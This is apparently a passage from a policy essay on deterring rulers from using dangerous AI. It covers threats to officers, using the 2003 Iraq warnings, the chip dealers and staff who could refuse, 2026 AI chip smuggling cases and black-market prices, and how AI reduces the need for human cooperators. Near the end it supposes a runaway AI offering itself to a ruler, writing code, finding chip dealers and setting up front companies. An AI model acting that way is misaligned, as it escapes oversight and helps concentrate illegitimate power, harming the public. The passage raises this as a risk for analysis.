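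The United States made such a threat to Saddam Hussein's subordinates in Iraq. In October 2002 President Bush said that if Saddam ordered desperate measures, "his generals would be well advised to refuse those orders". On 17 March 2003, just before the invasion, he told Iraqi soldiers and officials not to obey any command to use weapons of mass destruction. He said their fate would depend on what they did, and that following orders would be no defence.

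No Iraqi officer used such weapons, but Iraq had no usable stocks, so the warning had nothing to prevent. Bush had also warned Iraqis not to destroy oil wells. They set only about ten on fire, compared with more than 600 in Kuwait in 1991. That warning may have worked, but coalition troops seized the southern oilfields within days, and it is unclear whether Saddam ever ordered destruction on the 1991 scale. Two months later the American occupation authority disbanded the Iraqi army and dismissed senior members of the ruling party. Officers who hear a similar promise in future may doubt that holding back will protect their careers.

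An officer in this position faces threats from both sides. Suppose he thinks the ruler has a 90 percent chance of falling, and that the victors would then have a two in three chance of catching him. By his estimate, he has a 60 percent chance of being punished if he obeys a criminal order. If he thinks that punishment is as bad as being shot, he should refuse as long as the ruler has less than a 60 percent chance of shooting him for refusing. Foreign threats to officers therefore become stronger as the ruler becomes more likely to fall. But if the officer thinks an AI has cut the ruler's chance of falling to 50 percent, his risk from obeying drops to 33 percent, which weakens the foreign threat to him and to anyone else who helps the ruler.

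### Who could refuse to help

A ruler who wants to use a dangerous AI may depend on several kinds of people:

| Who | What the ruler needs from them | What outsiders can threaten | Main weakness of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip dealers | Hardware | Their freedom, business and supplies | High prices attract new dealers |
| Cloud companies | Rented computing power | Their income and access to new chips | A front company can hide the customer |
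| Data centre staff | Power, cooling and repairs | Later prosecution, future jobs abroad | They live within the ruler's reach |
| Engineers | Adapting and running the model | Later prosecution, future jobs abroad | AI can do a growing share of their work |
| Officers | Access to weapons and command systems | Prosecution if the ruler falls | They may expect the AI to save him |

Dealers and cloud companies abroad are the easiest to threaten, because the ruler cannot punish them for refusing. Staff inside the country need both a threat and an assurance, such as asylum for their families or amnesty for past crimes. They may also be able to obstruct the project without openly refusing. A technician can report that a cooling system needs another week of repairs, much as German officials in 1945 could delay a demolition until the Americans arrived.

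Enforcers do not have the staff to pursue every chip dealer. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a state with limited resources can deter several terrorist groups by threatening to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous. For chips, this would mean reserving the most intensive investigations and heaviest sentences for dealers who supply governments at war or close to collapse. A smuggler who faces the same sentence for selling to a Chinese internet company as to a desperate ruler has no more legal reason to refuse the ruler than the company.

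### Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips

American prosecutors have brought several large cases. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty. The US Department of Justice also announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). It accuses him of using false paperwork to send servers to China through other countries. He could spend up to 20 years in prison (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

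EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five prosecutions. The Super Micro indictment alleges that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. It also alleges that Sun and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, which could make other smugglers trust their partners less. But another defendant is still at large in Taiwan, and a court excluded key evidence in one of the five cases.

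Prosecutors can also take the goods. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia chips and cash from a network, based partly in Houston, that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Established companies are more likely to face fines. In 2023 the American manufacturer Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million fine for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. That was a little over twice the profit officials estimated it had made. If a fine is twice the profit and nothing else is at stake, it deters only a company that expects to be caught at least half the time.

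Black-market prices give some idea of the effect of enforcement. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from June that prices for Nvidia chips on China's black market had more than doubled despite the American crackdown. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that even five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. A customs freeze may explain part of that rise. By late November, Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, put the price of a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

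Such a large gap suggests that the controls have made chips scarce in China, since strong worldwide demand would raise prices in both countries. Rents also suggest scarcity: *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that the cost of renting a B300 in China rose almost 10 percent after the United States restricted remote access in mid-November, while American rents had fallen about 7 percent since October. Some dealers had run out of B300 servers. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of the prosecutions from the effects of the new rule or rising Chinese demand.

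The price gap is also the smuggler's profit. When a server sells for $3.4 million, the smuggler makes roughly $2.8 million before costs, so the dealer in the earlier example would earn his $30 million by selling eleven servers. Arresting some smugglers raises the reward for those who remain.

High prices limit how many chips a large country can buy, but they hardly matter to a ruler who wants only a few. One of the top open models fits in the memory of 16 H100s. A single B300 server has more memory than that, and $3.4 million is a small sum for most governments. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that a Shenzhen vendor said he sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians as well.

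Threats work better on legitimate companies. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that even before the November rule, Nvidia was requiring cloud partners abroad to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese business. Stan reports that after the rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and data centres in Asia looked for American customers instead. These companies depend on Nvidia and on American buyers, and they changed their plans within days. But the chips they no longer want are now on the resale market. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States passing chips to firms in South-East Asia.

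### When the ruler needs fewer people

Threatening a leader's suppliers and subordinates becomes less effective as AI takes over their work. Suppose a leader needs five people to cooperate, and foreign threats give each an even chance of refusing. If he can't replace anyone, he has about a 3 percent chance of getting all five. If he has three candidates for each post, his chance rises to 51 percent. If an AI can fill four of the posts, he needs only one person to agree, and his chance is 50 percent even without replacements.

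The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which people under a frightened regime rarely do. One officer's refusal may embarrass the others into refusing, or his execution may frighten them into obeying. Copies of one AI model would act more uniformly than people, so if the model obeys an order in one office, it will probably obey in all of them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could make coups easier by replacing people who might refuse to take part. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. An army that used AI to operate its drones and plan its attacks would need fewer of them. Developers could try to train models to refuse such orders too, but they cannot yet do this reliably.

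The AI could also replace the supplier. If a runaway AI offered its services to a ruler, as Shulman imagined, the ruler would not need a developer to sell it or a thief to steal it. The AI would have no career to lose and no fear of prison. It could write the code and train the ruler's staff, and it might also find chip dealers or set up front companies to rent computing power.

An AI that replaced a ruler's programmers and planners would still need hardware, electricity, and someone to replace failed parts. Until robots can do that work, technicians and chip dealers will remain exposed to threats. States could also require two people to approve any connection between an AI and a weapon, and build that requirement into the equipment. To remove it, a ruler would need willing engineers or an AI able to do the work.
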